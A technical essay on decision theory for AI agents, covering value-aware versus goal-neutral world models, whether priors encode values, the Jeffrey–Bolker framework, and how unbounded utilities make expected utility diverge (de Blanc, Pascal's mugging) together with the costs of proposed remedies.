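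Value-equivalence methods train the model on errors in value. An early version, value-aware model learning, minimizes the worst-case error across many possible value functions, because the true one is unknown at the start. Later methods, including MuZero, use the agent's current value estimates. Differentiable planning is more direct. An inner loop plans with the current model, and an outer loop adjusts the model to improve the results. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) extends this approach to groups of agents that exchange messages. In the flicker example, methods from either family would choose the alarm if training worked as intended, since tracking the flicker earns no reward.

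### Recent corrections and extensions

The usual way of training on value can introduce an error of its own. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, study models that predict several possible next states and are trained by sampling one of them. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with a probability of 0.6 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, so the correct average is 6. Training samples a state from the model and squares the difference between its value and 6. (Using real outcomes in place of the average adds the same amount to every model's loss.) If the model gives the good state a probability $p$, the expected loss is

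$$16p + 36(1-p)$$

The correct model, with $p = 0.6$, has a loss of 24. A model in which the action always succeeds has a loss of 16, so training selects the wrong model no matter how much data there is. In general, the loss includes the variance of the model's predicted values, which penalises a model for representing real uncertainty.

Voelcker and colleagues propose sampling the model at least twice to estimate the variance, then subtracting it from the loss. In this example the corrected loss is 0 for the true model and 16 for the overconfident one. They also prove that a model with no randomness can give correct one-step values even in a random environment, which supports the common use of such models.

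Other methods keep the prediction loss but change its weights. VaGraM, which Wei and colleagues describe, weights the error in each predicted variable by how steeply the value changes with that variable, so the flicker would get a weight of zero. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) explains how to apply similar weights to predictions many steps ahead. Even a crude weighting would work in the flicker example, as long as errors about the alarm counted slightly more than seven times as much as errors about the flicker.

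Work on multiple goals has made the contrast between goal-fitted and goal-neutral models less sharp. *VPFlow* (2026) treats two predicted states as equivalent for a given goal if they have the same value for that goal. If the set of goals is broad enough, fitting to value becomes a way of fitting the whole environment. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the result for the set of all value functions that change by at most $C$ per unit of distance between states. The largest squared error in value is then

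$$C^2\, W_1^2$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. No particular goal appears in this expression, but someone has to decide how to measure distance between states. If a change in the flicker counts as much as a change in the alarm, the average loss (with $C = 1$) is 0.25 for a model without the flicker and about 0.02 for a model without the alarm. Training would keep the flicker again.

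In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) show that some agents acquire a full model of their environment by learning only the value of each action in each state, without any training in prediction. If the goal is to reach the exit of a maze, a place $d$ steps away has a value of $\gamma^d$, so two places at the same distance have the same value. Values for other goals can distinguish them. In a random environment with finitely many states, exact values for a suitable set of goals, as many as there are states, determine all the transition probabilities. In a deterministic environment, a single goal is usually enough if its rewards give every state a different value.

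### The case for goal-neutral models

The main argument for a goal-neutral model is that an agent can reuse it. A model that tracks only the alarm is useless if the agent's next job depends on the flickering light. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* notes that an image model trained to focus on one task may need retraining for another. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let agents explore without any task reward, then reused the agents' world models for several tasks. Curiosity-driven exploration combined with models that learned to reconstruct observations gave the best results overall.

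Reuse is a good argument for a neutral model only if the model has room for what later tasks will need. A neutral model that has kept the flicker instead of the alarm cannot help with a task that depends on the alarm. Models fitted to goals can sometimes be reused too. Wei and colleagues report that one value-based system did almost twice as well on new tasks after training on 80 others, though they consider the general relationship between accuracy and transfer an open question.

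Observations also provide much more to learn from when rewards are rare. An agent that receives a reward once in 10,000 steps on average has about a 90% chance of receiving none in its first 1,000. A reward-fitted model learns almost nothing from those steps about how to obtain a reward, but a neutral model has thousands of numbers to predict in each camera image. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) found that removing the training signal from images hurt performance in far more games than removing the signal from rewards. A value-fitted model depends on the agent's value estimates, which are often poor early in training. Errors in those estimates can distort the model, which can then produce more errors.

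Many systems therefore train on both observations and rewards, so someone has to choose how much each counts. Wei and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between an accurate model and a value-equivalent one.

The most serious objection is that the objective may be wrong. Suppose pressing the button floods a neighbour's cellar, and the designers forgot to include this in the reward. A neutral model with enough capacity would predict the flood. The designers could notice it in the model's predictions, correct the reward and plan again with the same model. A model fitted to the original reward need not represent the cellar to fully satisfy the definition of proper value equivalence. More training on that reward would not expose the mistake, and correcting the reward would not be enough, because the model would lack a variable on which the new reward depends. Kwon and colleagues' car had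 the same problem when they changed the planner's preferences about obstacles that its model barely represented, although in that case the poor representation came from neutral training.

Wei and colleagues expect wrong rewards to be harder to find and fix in agents whose models are fitted to the goal. A designer who finds a false prediction cannot safely correct it in isolation, because the value estimates may depend on that error for their accuracy.

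Fitting a model to the goal also requires evidence about the goal. In the hidden tank example, the agent has none because it never observes the loss from an empty tank, so it cannot choose between the two programs by fitting to the goal either.

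## The view that a prior is partly a statement of values

Neither evidence nor its goal can determine whether the agent with the hidden tank should start from odds of 4 to 1 or 1 to 4. Some theorists doubt that there is a fact about which odds are right. They think a prior partly reflects how much an agent cares about each way the world might be, and they see no sharp line between what it believes and what it values. If they are right, a prior that favours one program over another may be a preference that looks like a belief, rather than an error.

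### Choices do not reveal the split

The agent that thinks the tank has a 4/5 chance of being full expects to lose 1 by filling it and 0.6 by leaving it. A second agent thinks the tank is equally likely to be full or empty, but cares more about what happens if it is full. It counts every loss 1.6 times as much if the tank is full and 0.4 times as much if it is empty.

| Action | Original utilities: full (4/5), empty (1/5) | Expected utility | Rescaled utilities: full (1/2), empty (1/2) | Expected utility |
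|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | −1, −1 | −1 | −1.6, −0.4 | −1 |
| Leave | 0, −3 | −0.6 | 0, −1.2 | −0.6 |

Both agents leave the tank alone, and they would agree about any other action too. For any state $s$ and action $a$, an observer can replace the probabilities $P$ with others, $\tilde P$, that rule out no state $P$ allows, and rescale the utilities to match:

$$\tilde U(s,a) = \frac{P(s)}{\tilde P(s)}\,U(s,a)$$

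The new probabilities cancel when the agent computes expected utility. The agent whose programming language favours an empty tank can also be described as giving even odds but counting losses 0.4 times as much if the tank is full and 1.6 times as much if it is empty. So two agents that seem to disagree about how likely the tank is to be empty might instead agree on the odds and disagree about which losses matter more.

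Utility is state-dependent when the same result is worth more in one state than in another. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) gives the example of a choice between one dollar if there is no hyperinflation in the next ten years and ten dollars if there is. Ten dollars would buy very little during hyperinflation, so even a person who expected it might choose the one dollar. Their choice therefore doesn't show that they think hyperinflation is less than about 9% likely, as it would if a dollar were worth the same in both states.

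Savage's theorem yields a single set of probabilities only if each prize is assumed to have the same utility in every state. We cannot tell from an agent's choices whether this assumption is true, because Savage's axioms require the ranking of prizes to be the same in every state, and doubling all the utilities in one state leaves that ranking unchanged.

Thomas Kwa's *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who both start funding research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. April thinks the research has a 10% chance of success and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn puts the chance at 0.001% but thinks success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. The expected value is equivalent to saving a billion lives in both cases, so they make the same donation.

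We could still tell them apart by their other choices. April would pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the research succeeds, while Autumn would normally pay a tenth of a cent. For Autumn to pay $10, a dollar would have to be worth more than 10,000 times as much to Autumn in a world where the research succeeds. Such values are possible but bizarre, and people usually rule out bizarre values when they infer beliefs from behaviour.

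Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and an investor values an extra dollar twice as much in a bad year. The investor makes the same choices as someone who values dollars equally in both kinds of year but thinks a bad year has a probability of 2/3. Kwa notes that professional traders often calculate with such adjusted probabilities because the mathematics is easier.

One of Kwa's readers objects that wrong probabilities stop giving the right expected values when evidence arrives. A founder might prefer to believe that a startup has a 90% chance of making $1 billion, when in fact it has a 10% chance of making $9 billion. Both give an expected value of $0.9 billion. Suppose the founder then gets news that is twice as probable if the startup will succeed as if it will fail. The correct probability rises from 10% to about 18%, for an expected value of $1.64 billion, but the founder's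 rises from 90% to only about 95%, for an expected value of $0.95 billion. The founder's probability would have to be 164% to match the correct value, which is impossible.

This happens because the founder has rescaled only the startup's profits. Suppose a buyer offers $1.2 billion for the company. With correct beliefs, the founder should accept before the news and refuse afterwards. Full rescaling also divides the value of the offer by 9 if the startup would succeed and multiplies it by 9 if it would fail. After the news, the offer is then worth about 0.69 and the startup 0.95, so the founder correctly refuses. Updating multiplies each state's probability by the same likelihood whether the founder has the correct beliefs or the original beliefs with fully rescaled values, so both lead to the same choices whatever the evidence.

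Whether there is more to discover depends on what one takes as basic. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* describes the orthodox view, which treats preferences as fundamental and derives probabilities and utilities from them. On that view, if preferences don't determine the split between probabilities and utilities, nothing else does. But the physicist E. T. Jaynes derived the rules of probability from requirements on consistent reasoning, before introducing any goals. Someone who starts there can say that the two tank agents have different beliefs, even though no choice reveals the difference.

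### The Jeffrey–Bolker framework

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in which an agent ranks events, including its own actions. Each event $E$ has a probability $P(E)$ and a value $V(E)$, the utility the agent expects if $E$ is true. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, presents the framework geometrically, building on ideas from Vladimir Nesov and Scott Garrabrant. Define

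$$Q(E) = P(E)\,V(E)$$

If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities, and their $Q$s add up in the same way. Each event is therefore an arrow on a graph, with $P$ across and $Q$ up. Combining exclusive events means adding their arrows, and an event's value is the slope of its arrow. The agent prefers steeper arrows, so any change to the graph that preserves the order of the slopes leaves its preferences the same. The permitted changes are

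$$P' = dP + cQ, \qquad Q' = bP + aQ, \qquad ad - bc > 0$$

as long as every possible event keeps a positive $P'$. Changing $a$ or $b$ multiplies the utilities or adds a constant to them, as in ordinary theory. The unusual change is to $c$, because it makes probabilities depend on values.

In Demski's example, a traveller can go left or right and may be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left to a swamp. All four combinations start out equally likely. Demski rotates the graph by 30 degrees, but a simpler change, subtracting half of $Q$ from $P$, has a similar effect:

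| Event | $P$ | $V$ | $P'$ | $V'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, go left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left World, go right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right World, go left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right World, go right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |
| Go left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.29 |
| Go right | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5625 | −0.22 |

The order of the values is unchanged, and the traveller still goes left. At first, the choice of path gave no information about which world the traveller was in, but now the probability of Left World is 29% if the traveller goes left and 67% if the traveller goes right. Demski admits this correlation is weird, but it follows from the framework.

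The framework allows less freedom than state-dependent utility does. Events with the same value keep the same relative probabilities, because the change multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Filling the tank costs 1 whether it was full or empty, so the odds of those two events must stay at 4 to 1, which rules out the version with even odds. In that version, filling a full tank is worse than filling an empty one, while in the original they are equally bad. An agent's ranking of the two events would therefore show which version describes it. But no agent ever chooses between them, since no action determines whether the tank was already full. Evidence of the ranking would have to come from something other than the agent's choices, such as its own report.

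If some events were arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, any $c$ other than zero would make some probability negative, so the preferences would determine the probabilities. Sceptics also ask why $P$ should be called a probability. Bolker's axioms guarantee only that the ranking matches a ratio of two measures, and calling the denominator a probability is an interpretation. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) give axioms under which a ranking of events corresponds to a probability and a utility.

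Demski also likes the framework because people find it fairly easy to compare events but almost impossible to evaluate complete descriptions of the world. An agent that directly values "my friend is happy" does not need a utility function over arrangements of atoms, so it might find it easier to keep its goal when its theory of physics changes. Critics reply that this at best suggests a solution, since someone still has to specify the language that describes the events and how the values of those events should change as the agent learns.

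### Caring about possible worlds

Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considers what a prior over entire possible worlds could mean, and sets out four readings:

| Which worlds are real | What a world's weight represents | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| One | Belief that this world is the real one | Which world is real seems arbitrary, and most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would be very lucky to exist |
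| All | Belief that one is in this world | Before any observation, no world seems likelier than another, but the weights cannot all be equal |
| All, to different degrees | How real this world is | Nobody knows what sets the degrees |
| All | How much one cares about this world | The weights seem arbitrary, and values are already hard to understand |

Dai mainly objects that a prior should represent total ignorance, yet any particular prior contains some information. The universal prior, for example, contains information about which programming language its designer chose. Appealing to evolution as the source of a sensible prior doesn't solve this, because evolution needed a prior of its own, to the extent that it works like Bayesian updating. Dai leans towards interpreting priors in terms of caring because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. Dai (2007) had already argued against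 a single objective weighting in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, noting that computation covers only a small part of mathematics.

Garrabrant argues that caring can do all the work of a simplicity prior. In an imagined conversation, one speaker hopes that creatures in a simple simulated universe will survive, and keeps hoping after learning that nobody will run the simulation. The speaker cares much less after hearing that the universe's rules take millions of bits to describe. Suppose every possible universe $w$ exists, none more than any other, and an agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

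$$\sum_w 2^{-\ell(w)}\,U(w,a)$$

where $\ell(w)$ is the length of the universe's description. An agent that used the same weights as probabilities would make exactly the same choices. Garrabrant's speaker prepares for simple things to happen because simple universes matter more, and asks how this differs from expecting them.

This seems unfair to people in complicated universes, since 20 extra bits reduce their importance by a factor of about a million. Garrabrant replies that there is no neutral way to compare the sizes of infinite collections. Suppose each universe is an infinite tape of random bits, and a computer reads only as many bits as it needs. A 10-bit program appears at the start of one tape in 1,024, and a 12-bit program at the start of one in 4,096. So caring equally about every tape means caring four times as much about the shorter program.

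Dai doubts that people value simplicity this much. A human brain can hold only a finite amount of information, which limits how far the weights a person gives to different worlds can differ from a universal prior. An agent that used a universal prior might look reasonable to us while having the wrong values. The difference could still be huge. If describing a person's weights takes 100 bits, the universal prior might give some world only $2^{-100}$ of the weight the person gives it. A predictor could make up for that with evidence, but evidence would not show an agent that it cared about the wrong worlds.

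Another critic of Garrabrant imagines a voice from the sky that everyone on Earth hears. Describing a universe where this happens might take hundreds of extra bits, so someone who weighted their concern for universes strictly by description length would give almost no thought to what to do there. The critic thinks it would still be sensible to plan for it, which suggests that people's concern for a world falls more slowly than that as the world gets more complicated.

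### Matolcsi's bets and weights

Matolcsi prefers to ask what someone would bet rather than what probability they assign, but the terms of the bet matter. Money doesn't work as the stake in the hyperinflation case, so Matolcsi tries chocolate. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, researchers toss a fair coin and wake a sleeper once for heads or twice for tails, erasing the memory of each waking. At each waking, the sleeper chooses between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate if a random number between 0 and 1 is below $p$. The probability of heads is supposed to be the value of $p$ at which the sleeper has no preference.

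If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, the answer is 1/3. If they are only as good as one, the sleeper wants to maximise the chance of at least one chocolate. That chance is $\frac12$ when betting on heads, so the bets are equally good when

$$\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12\big(1-(1-p)^2\big) = \tfrac12$$

which gives $p \approx 0.382$. The supposed probability of heads therefore depends on how much a repeated experience is worth.

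Matolcsi's best candidate for a prize is a happy planet that appears somewhere far away. Its value should be the same whether or not there is hyperinflation, so it satisfies the assumption behind Savage's theorem. But it might be worth less in a universe already full of happy planets, which makes it a poor prize for a bet on how many alien civilisations exist. And if the bet is on whether we live in a simulation, it is unclear whether the planet would be inside the simulation. Matolcsi still uses probabilities for questions like whether it will rain, but asks only which action would be better when the questions are stranger.

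Matolcsi (2026) still needs weights on worlds to compare actions. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* rejects Garrabrant's weights and suggests giving only about 0.1% of one's care to weightings based on mathematical simplicity. The rest goes to many other weightings, such as those based on how dramatic or beautiful a world is. Matolcsi argues that starting with simplicity alone would be cheating, because the idea became attractive only after physics had succeeded.

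An agent that cares about many possible worlds can still act as if ordinary physics holds, because its actions here have little effect on the other worlds. Suppose someone cares about worlds with dragons and worlds without them. A good policy is to buy a sword only after seeing many dragons. Someone who follows this policy and has seen no dragons doesn't buy a sword, although they still care about dragon worlds as much as before.

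Some story might connect a simple-looking world to the most dramatic one. For example, a deity in the dramatic world might choose its heirs from people raised in simple-looking worlds. Matolcsi gives such stories a weight of 0.1%, then cuts it to a quarter of that, about 0.025%, because they are contrived. Simple worlds get 0.1%, so they account for about 80% of the influence of one's actions. Matolcsi then raises this figure to 99%, partly because it is hard to know what a strange deity would want, but admits that the numbers are more or less invented.

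Informal weights have a clear advantage over a formula. If a formula gives more weight to places with short descriptions, a civilisation can make itself more important by building the largest golden obelisk in the universe, since "the place with the largest obelisk" is a short description. Rival civilisations would then build larger ones, a systematic distortion that wastes resources and grows with their power. Matolcsi's informal weights give obelisks no importance. But Matolcsi worries that the freedom to choose weights informally also allows adjusting them until they give whatever answer seemed right to begin with.

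### Can a prior still be wrong?

Matolcsi takes issue with a person who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. Under the caring reading, this person might just care a great deal about worlds where Bigfoot is there, but most people who said this would be making an ordinary mistake. Someone who began by treating every frequency of Bigfoots per room as equally likely, and then looked into 1,000 empty rooms, should give the next room a probability of 1 in 1,002. If they still say 50%, they have miscalculated what follows from their own prior. And if they walk into the room without hesitating, their actions don't match the belief they state or any plausible values that could replace it.

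A perfectly consistent believer in Bigfoot is harder to argue against. This person pays 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Bigfoot is in the next room, loses, and buys another ticket at the next door. On the caring reading, they would have to care as much about worlds where a Bigfoot follows a thousand empty rooms as about worlds where the next room is empty too. On this reading, we can call these values strange and point out that the believer keeps losing money in ordinary worlds, but we cannot say the believer is factually wrong.

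A commenter on Dai's essay asks why people shouldn't then adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, under which everything turns out well. Dai replies that people cannot simply choose what to care about, just as they cannot satisfy themselves by giving every outcome infinite utility. Even if someone proved that all possible worlds are real, most people would not put all their savings into lottery tickets, which suggests that they already care about worlds where tickets usually lose. Dai attributes actual wishful thinking to a flaw in the brain, which rewards people for expecting good things even when the expectation comes from bad reasoning.

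This is a reasonable account of why people do not behave that way, but it makes the theory hard to test. One of Garrabrant's readers points out that the same reasoning could defend a belief in a teapot orbiting between Mars and Jupiter, since a believer could claim to care most about solar systems that contain one. Garrabrant accepts that there is no objective difference between this preference and the preference for simple universes. The same reader imagines two groups that use different simplicity priors to predict an experiment. The group whose prediction fails can keep its prior by saying that it turned out to be in a more complicated world.

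*PSA*, a 2026 overview of the debate, finds the caring reading unmotivated because probabilities should not depend entirely on preferences. It proposes adding up everything that happens in all possible worlds without weights, using number systems in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. But the total would depend on the order of addition, and the most natural order may come from a universal computer, which would bring back the choice of language.

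### Building an agent

Someone who builds an agent has to give it a prior. On the caring reading, if nobody can find out how often tanks like the hidden one are full, the builder can ask how much the people affected care about each possibility. But the 4 to 1 odds came from a programming language, and nobody decided that losses matter four times as much if the tank is full. A person's own prior might be a legitimate preference, but this prior doesn't reflect anyone's preference, so on Dai's account the agent would have the wrong values.

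On this view, it is also a mistake to combine parts from different descriptions of the same agent. The agent leaves the tank alone with either the original odds and the original losses or even odds and the rescaled losses. But even odds with the original losses give −1 for filling and −1.5 for leaving, so the agent fills it. A developer could make this mistake by assuming the wrong beliefs when inferring someone's utilities from their choices, then pairing those utilities with better probabilities. This supports the proposal that an AI should learn a person's prior along with their values.

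It still helps in practice to keep beliefs and values apart. The reader who raised the startup objection adds that nobody knows a better way to learn the right combination of the two than to get each right separately. Developers can change an agent's goal without teaching it meteorology again, and they can check its forecast of rain against the weather, but they have no such check on the tank.

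## Do unlikely hypotheses decide what the agent does?

The agent with the hidden tank compared two hypotheses, both with substantial weight. A universal prior also includes infinitely many other programs that fit the same readings, nearly all with tiny weights. If those programs could determine what the agent does, its choices would depend on a part of the prior that its designers would never examine.

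Unlikely hypotheses might decide what the agent does because their stakes are large enough to outweigh their low probability. This might also happen because a short program contains agents of its own, who care about the prior's predictions and can influence them.

### Stakes that grow faster than the prior falls

Suppose an agent wants there to be happy lives, and each additional life counts as much as the last. Imagine a program that reproduces everything the agent has observed so far, then creates $m^2$ happy lives if the agent presses a certain button. The program's code has to include the number $m$. Writing $m$ in binary takes about $\log_2 m$ bits, and marking where it ends takes roughly another $2\log_2\log_2 m$. If the rest of the code takes $C$ bits, the program's weight is about

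$$2^{-(C+\log_2 m+2\log_2\log_2 m)}=\frac{2^{-C}}{m(\log_2 m)^2}$$

Multiplying by the utility, $m^2$, gives the program's contribution to the expected utility of pressing the button:

$$2^{-C}\,\frac{m}{(\log_2 m)^2}$$

The weights have a finite sum, but the contributions grow with $m$, so their sum diverges. With $C=100$, a single contribution passes 1 near $m=2^{114}$ and reaches about $3\times10^{25}$ at $m=2^{200}$.

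A realistic $C$ would be far larger, because the code has to contain all the agent's observations. With a $C$ of one million, a single program's contribution to the sum passes 1 near $m=2^{1{,}000{,}040}$, and the sum still diverges. More evidence does not rule out these programs, since each has the evidence built in. Diminishing returns don't stop the divergence either. If utility is the logarithm of the number of lives, a slightly longer program can create $2^{m^2}$ lives, which again gives a utility of $m^2$.

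*The trouble with unbounded utility functions* describes a similar program, which hard-codes the past and then simulates one long happy life an enormous number of times. It adds that a program need not specify in advance what the agent values. As long as some universes have provably high utility, the program can search for one above any given level and then create it.

An agent that considers only programs up to some maximum length gets a finite answer, but the answer depends on that length. With $C=100$, programs of up to 150 bits add less than a billionth to the expected utility of pressing the button, while programs of up to 200 bits add more than $10^{18}$. Suppose another set of programs, each three bits longer, creates the lives only if the agent does *not* press. At any maximum length, this set contributes several hundred times less than the first, so an agent that considers long enough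 programs will press the button whatever the ordinary reasons against it. If the programming language instead made the second set three bits shorter than the first, the agent would refuse to press. The distortion is systematic, and it gets worse as the agent becomes able to consider more hypotheses.

### De Blanc's theorems

The problem does not depend on the details of this example. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, models the environment as an unknown function that turns one whole number into another. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, $k$. Its expected utility is the sum, over all hypotheses $f$ that fit the results so far, of

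$$p(f)\,U(f(k))$$

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the probability of every computable function that fits the data is at least some positive computable function of that hypothesis's position in a numbered list of programs. The second is that the absolute value of the utility function is at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, the sum that defines expected utility does not converge. If the utility function is computable, expected utility converges if and only if the utility function is bounded.

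The proof defines $B(x)$ as the largest output that any of the first $x$ programs in the list gives for input $k$. For any computable function $F$, there is a program that refers to its own position $n$ in the list and outputs $F(n)$, so $B(n)$ is at least $F(n)$. Therefore $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

De Blanc turns each record-breaking program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis repeats the known answers for the inputs the agent has tried, and for $k$ it gives the first output whose utility is sure to be at least as large as the record in absolute value. The hypothesis's position in the list is computable, so a computable function limits how improbable it can be. The records exceed that limit infinitely often. Infinitely many terms in the sum are therefore at least 1 in absolute value, so the sum cannot converge.

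De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and has a utility function over everything it will ever perceive. Suppose a program can verify, for any given number, that some finite beginnings of histories guarantee a utility above it. Then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utilities are also unbounded below in the same sense, every policy's expected utility is undefined. An AIXI with a fixed lifetime and rewards between 0 and 1 avoids the problem because its total reward is bounded.

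De Blanc considers the focus on perceptions perhaps the most questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves. The second theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about hidden states, such as the contents of a tank. Unlikely hypotheses could still decide what such an agent does, because the happy lives in the button example are not perceptions either.

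A utility function that no computer can calculate might also avoid the problem. De Blanc's example is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's perceptions. This length has no upper limit, but according to the paper its expected value is finite. That is true for the paper's sample prior, which halves the weight at each step down the list, but not for the universal prior, whose weights fall more slowly. A typical number $m$ takes about $\log_2 m$ bits to describe. Multiplying $\log_2 m$ by the weight of $m$ gives $2^{-C}/(m\log_2 m)$, and the sum of these terms still grows to infinity, though extremely slowly.

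### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) shows how someone might exploit such an agent. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ people unless the agent hands over five dollars. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes believing in God worthwhile.

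The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so $3\uparrow3=27$. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so $3\uparrow\uparrow3$ is $3^{27}$, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give an exponential tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, and four give a vastly larger number.

A full description of a person with such powers would be much longer than the English phrase, so the threat is very unlikely. But a short program can calculate the number of victims, $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$. Even if the threat's probability had as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, the expected number of victims would be practically as large. Most people would dismiss the threat, but an AI that simply followed the calculation would give up the five dollars, or anything else the stranger asked for.

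A low prior can offset smaller payoffs more easily. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers a stranger who offers to save a googol lives, or $10^{100}$. If the hypothesis takes more than 332 bits to describe, its prior is below $10^{-100}$, which is low enough to offset the payoff. To offset a payoff of a googolplex lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol, the hypothesis would need more than three googol bits, far more than it takes to describe the stranger's story.

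Hypotheses with a combined weight of $2^{-100}$ can change the agent's forecast of an event by at most $2^{-100}$, because no hypothesis can give an event a probability above 1. But they can change its expected utility by any amount, because nothing limits the utility they predict. The bound on a universal predictor's total error therefore doesn't prevent unlikely hypotheses from determining the choices of an agent that multiplies its forecasts by unbounded utilities.

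One reply is that the unlikely possibilities cancel out. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a "many muggers" response within ordinary decision theory. It is modelled on the objection that Pascal ignored all the other possible gods. A stranger who would kill people unless paid is easy to imagine only because the stranger is standing there, but other beings might kill just as many people if the agent does pay.

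This is sensible advice for people, who notice some remote possibilities and overlook others. But an agent that sums over its hypotheses needs the threat and its opposite to cancel almost exactly. If the stranger's words make the threat even slightly more likely to be true than its opposite, multiplying that difference by $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ gives an enormous number. One of Yudkowsky's readers argues that the words do make the threat more likely, since people keep their promises more often than chance would predict. If the sums on both sides diverge, subtracting one from the other gives no definite answer.

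### What the remedies cost

A bounded utility function guarantees that expected utility converges. Suppose an agent's utility for $n$ happy lives is

$$U(n)=\frac{n}{n+10^{10}}$$

which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Programs with a combined weight of $2^{-100}$ can then change expected utility by at most $2^{-100}$, and the agent ignores the mugger.

The drawback of a bounded utility function is that it also gives very little weight to very large differences between outcomes. If the maximum utility is 1, ten trillion lives might have a utility of about 0.999. An agent that is sure of that many lives will then refuse any gamble with more than a 0.1% chance of leaving nobody alive, however many lives the gamble would otherwise create. Some people might agree with that choice, but refusing the same gamble is harder to defend when the lives are far away and the agent's decision makes no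 difference to anyone else.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory has at least one of three unpleasant properties. It may be timid, which means it sometimes passes up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. It may be reckless, which means it gives up something certain, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormously better. Or it may deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

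The dilemma appears when an agent with a guaranteed prize is offered a chain of trades, each of which multiplies the prize by a million but reduces the chance of getting it by 1% of its current value. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after a thousand of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000. An agent that accepts every trade, and thinks a series of improvements is an improvement overall, has to prefer this long shot to the original guarantee. An agent is timid if it stops at some point no matter how large the next prize is, as an agent with bounded utility does.

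A bound makes the sum converge, but the agent can still be mugged if the bound is too high. If the best outcome is $10^{50}$ times as important as five dollars, a probability of $2^{-100}$ is enough to make the agent pay. Protection against mugging requires a bound low enough that the probabilities a mugger can create don't make paying worthwhile, and choosing one is a decision about values.

#### Penalties in the prior

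Another remedy keeps the utility function but lowers each hypothesis's probability in proportion to the number of people the agent could affect. In the button example, this divides each program's weight by $m^2$. The contributions become $2^{-C}/\big(m(\log_2 m)^2\big)$ and sum to about $2^{-100}$ when $C=100$. The penalty avoids de Blanc's theorem because the weights can now fall faster than any computable function.

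The economist Robin Hanson proposed a rationale for this. If $N$ people exist, only a few can decide the fate of all the others, so the chance of being one of those few is roughly $1/N$. With this penalty, the importance of the mugger's offer depends on the evidence for it and not on the number of lives.

Yudkowsky points out that it can also make the agent impossible to convince. In a story, the stranger tears open the sky and shows the agent the machine that would save a googolplex people. The agent still refuses to pay, because it would need about a googol bits of evidence to be convinced, and human eyes deliver perhaps a million bits a second after early processing. The agent would also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if the theory implied that humanity's descendants could create that many people.

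The penalty is easier to overcome when the numbers are less extreme. If the future could contain $10^{80}$ centuries of life, Yudkowsky puts the prior chance of being among the hundred billion people who have lived on Earth so far, and on whom that future depends, at about $10^{-68}$. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence. Despite these doubts, Yudkowsky sees no better candidate for a prior than one that penalises both complexity and influence.

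Hanson's rationale does not cover every large stake. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* notes that the rationale seems to require that moral worth be tied to agency. A universe might contain vast numbers of beings who can suffer but cannot make decisions. The agent could not have been one of them, so their number gives it no reason to think its own position unlikely.

A penalty on running time seems less arbitrary, because it concerns computation rather than people. One version, the speed prior, divides a program's weight by the number of steps it takes. Simulating $m^2$ lives takes at least $m^2$ steps, so the sum of contributions in the button example converges again. But if the objective is a number on a screen, a program only has to calculate and print about $2\log_2 m$ binary digits to display $m^2$. The sum still diverges after dividing by that running time.

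The penalty also changes what the agent believes about the world. Yudkowsky asks whether we should conclude that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes much less computation. If real galaxies took $2^{100}$ times as many steps to simulate, the agent would start with odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 against them. If the backdrop produced every telescope image correctly, those images would never change the odds. An agent whose goal included people in distant galaxies would then give those people almost no weight in its decisions.

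#### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could also discard every hypothesis below some threshold. If it keeps only programs with at least one millionth of the total weight, at most a million remain, so the sum is finite.

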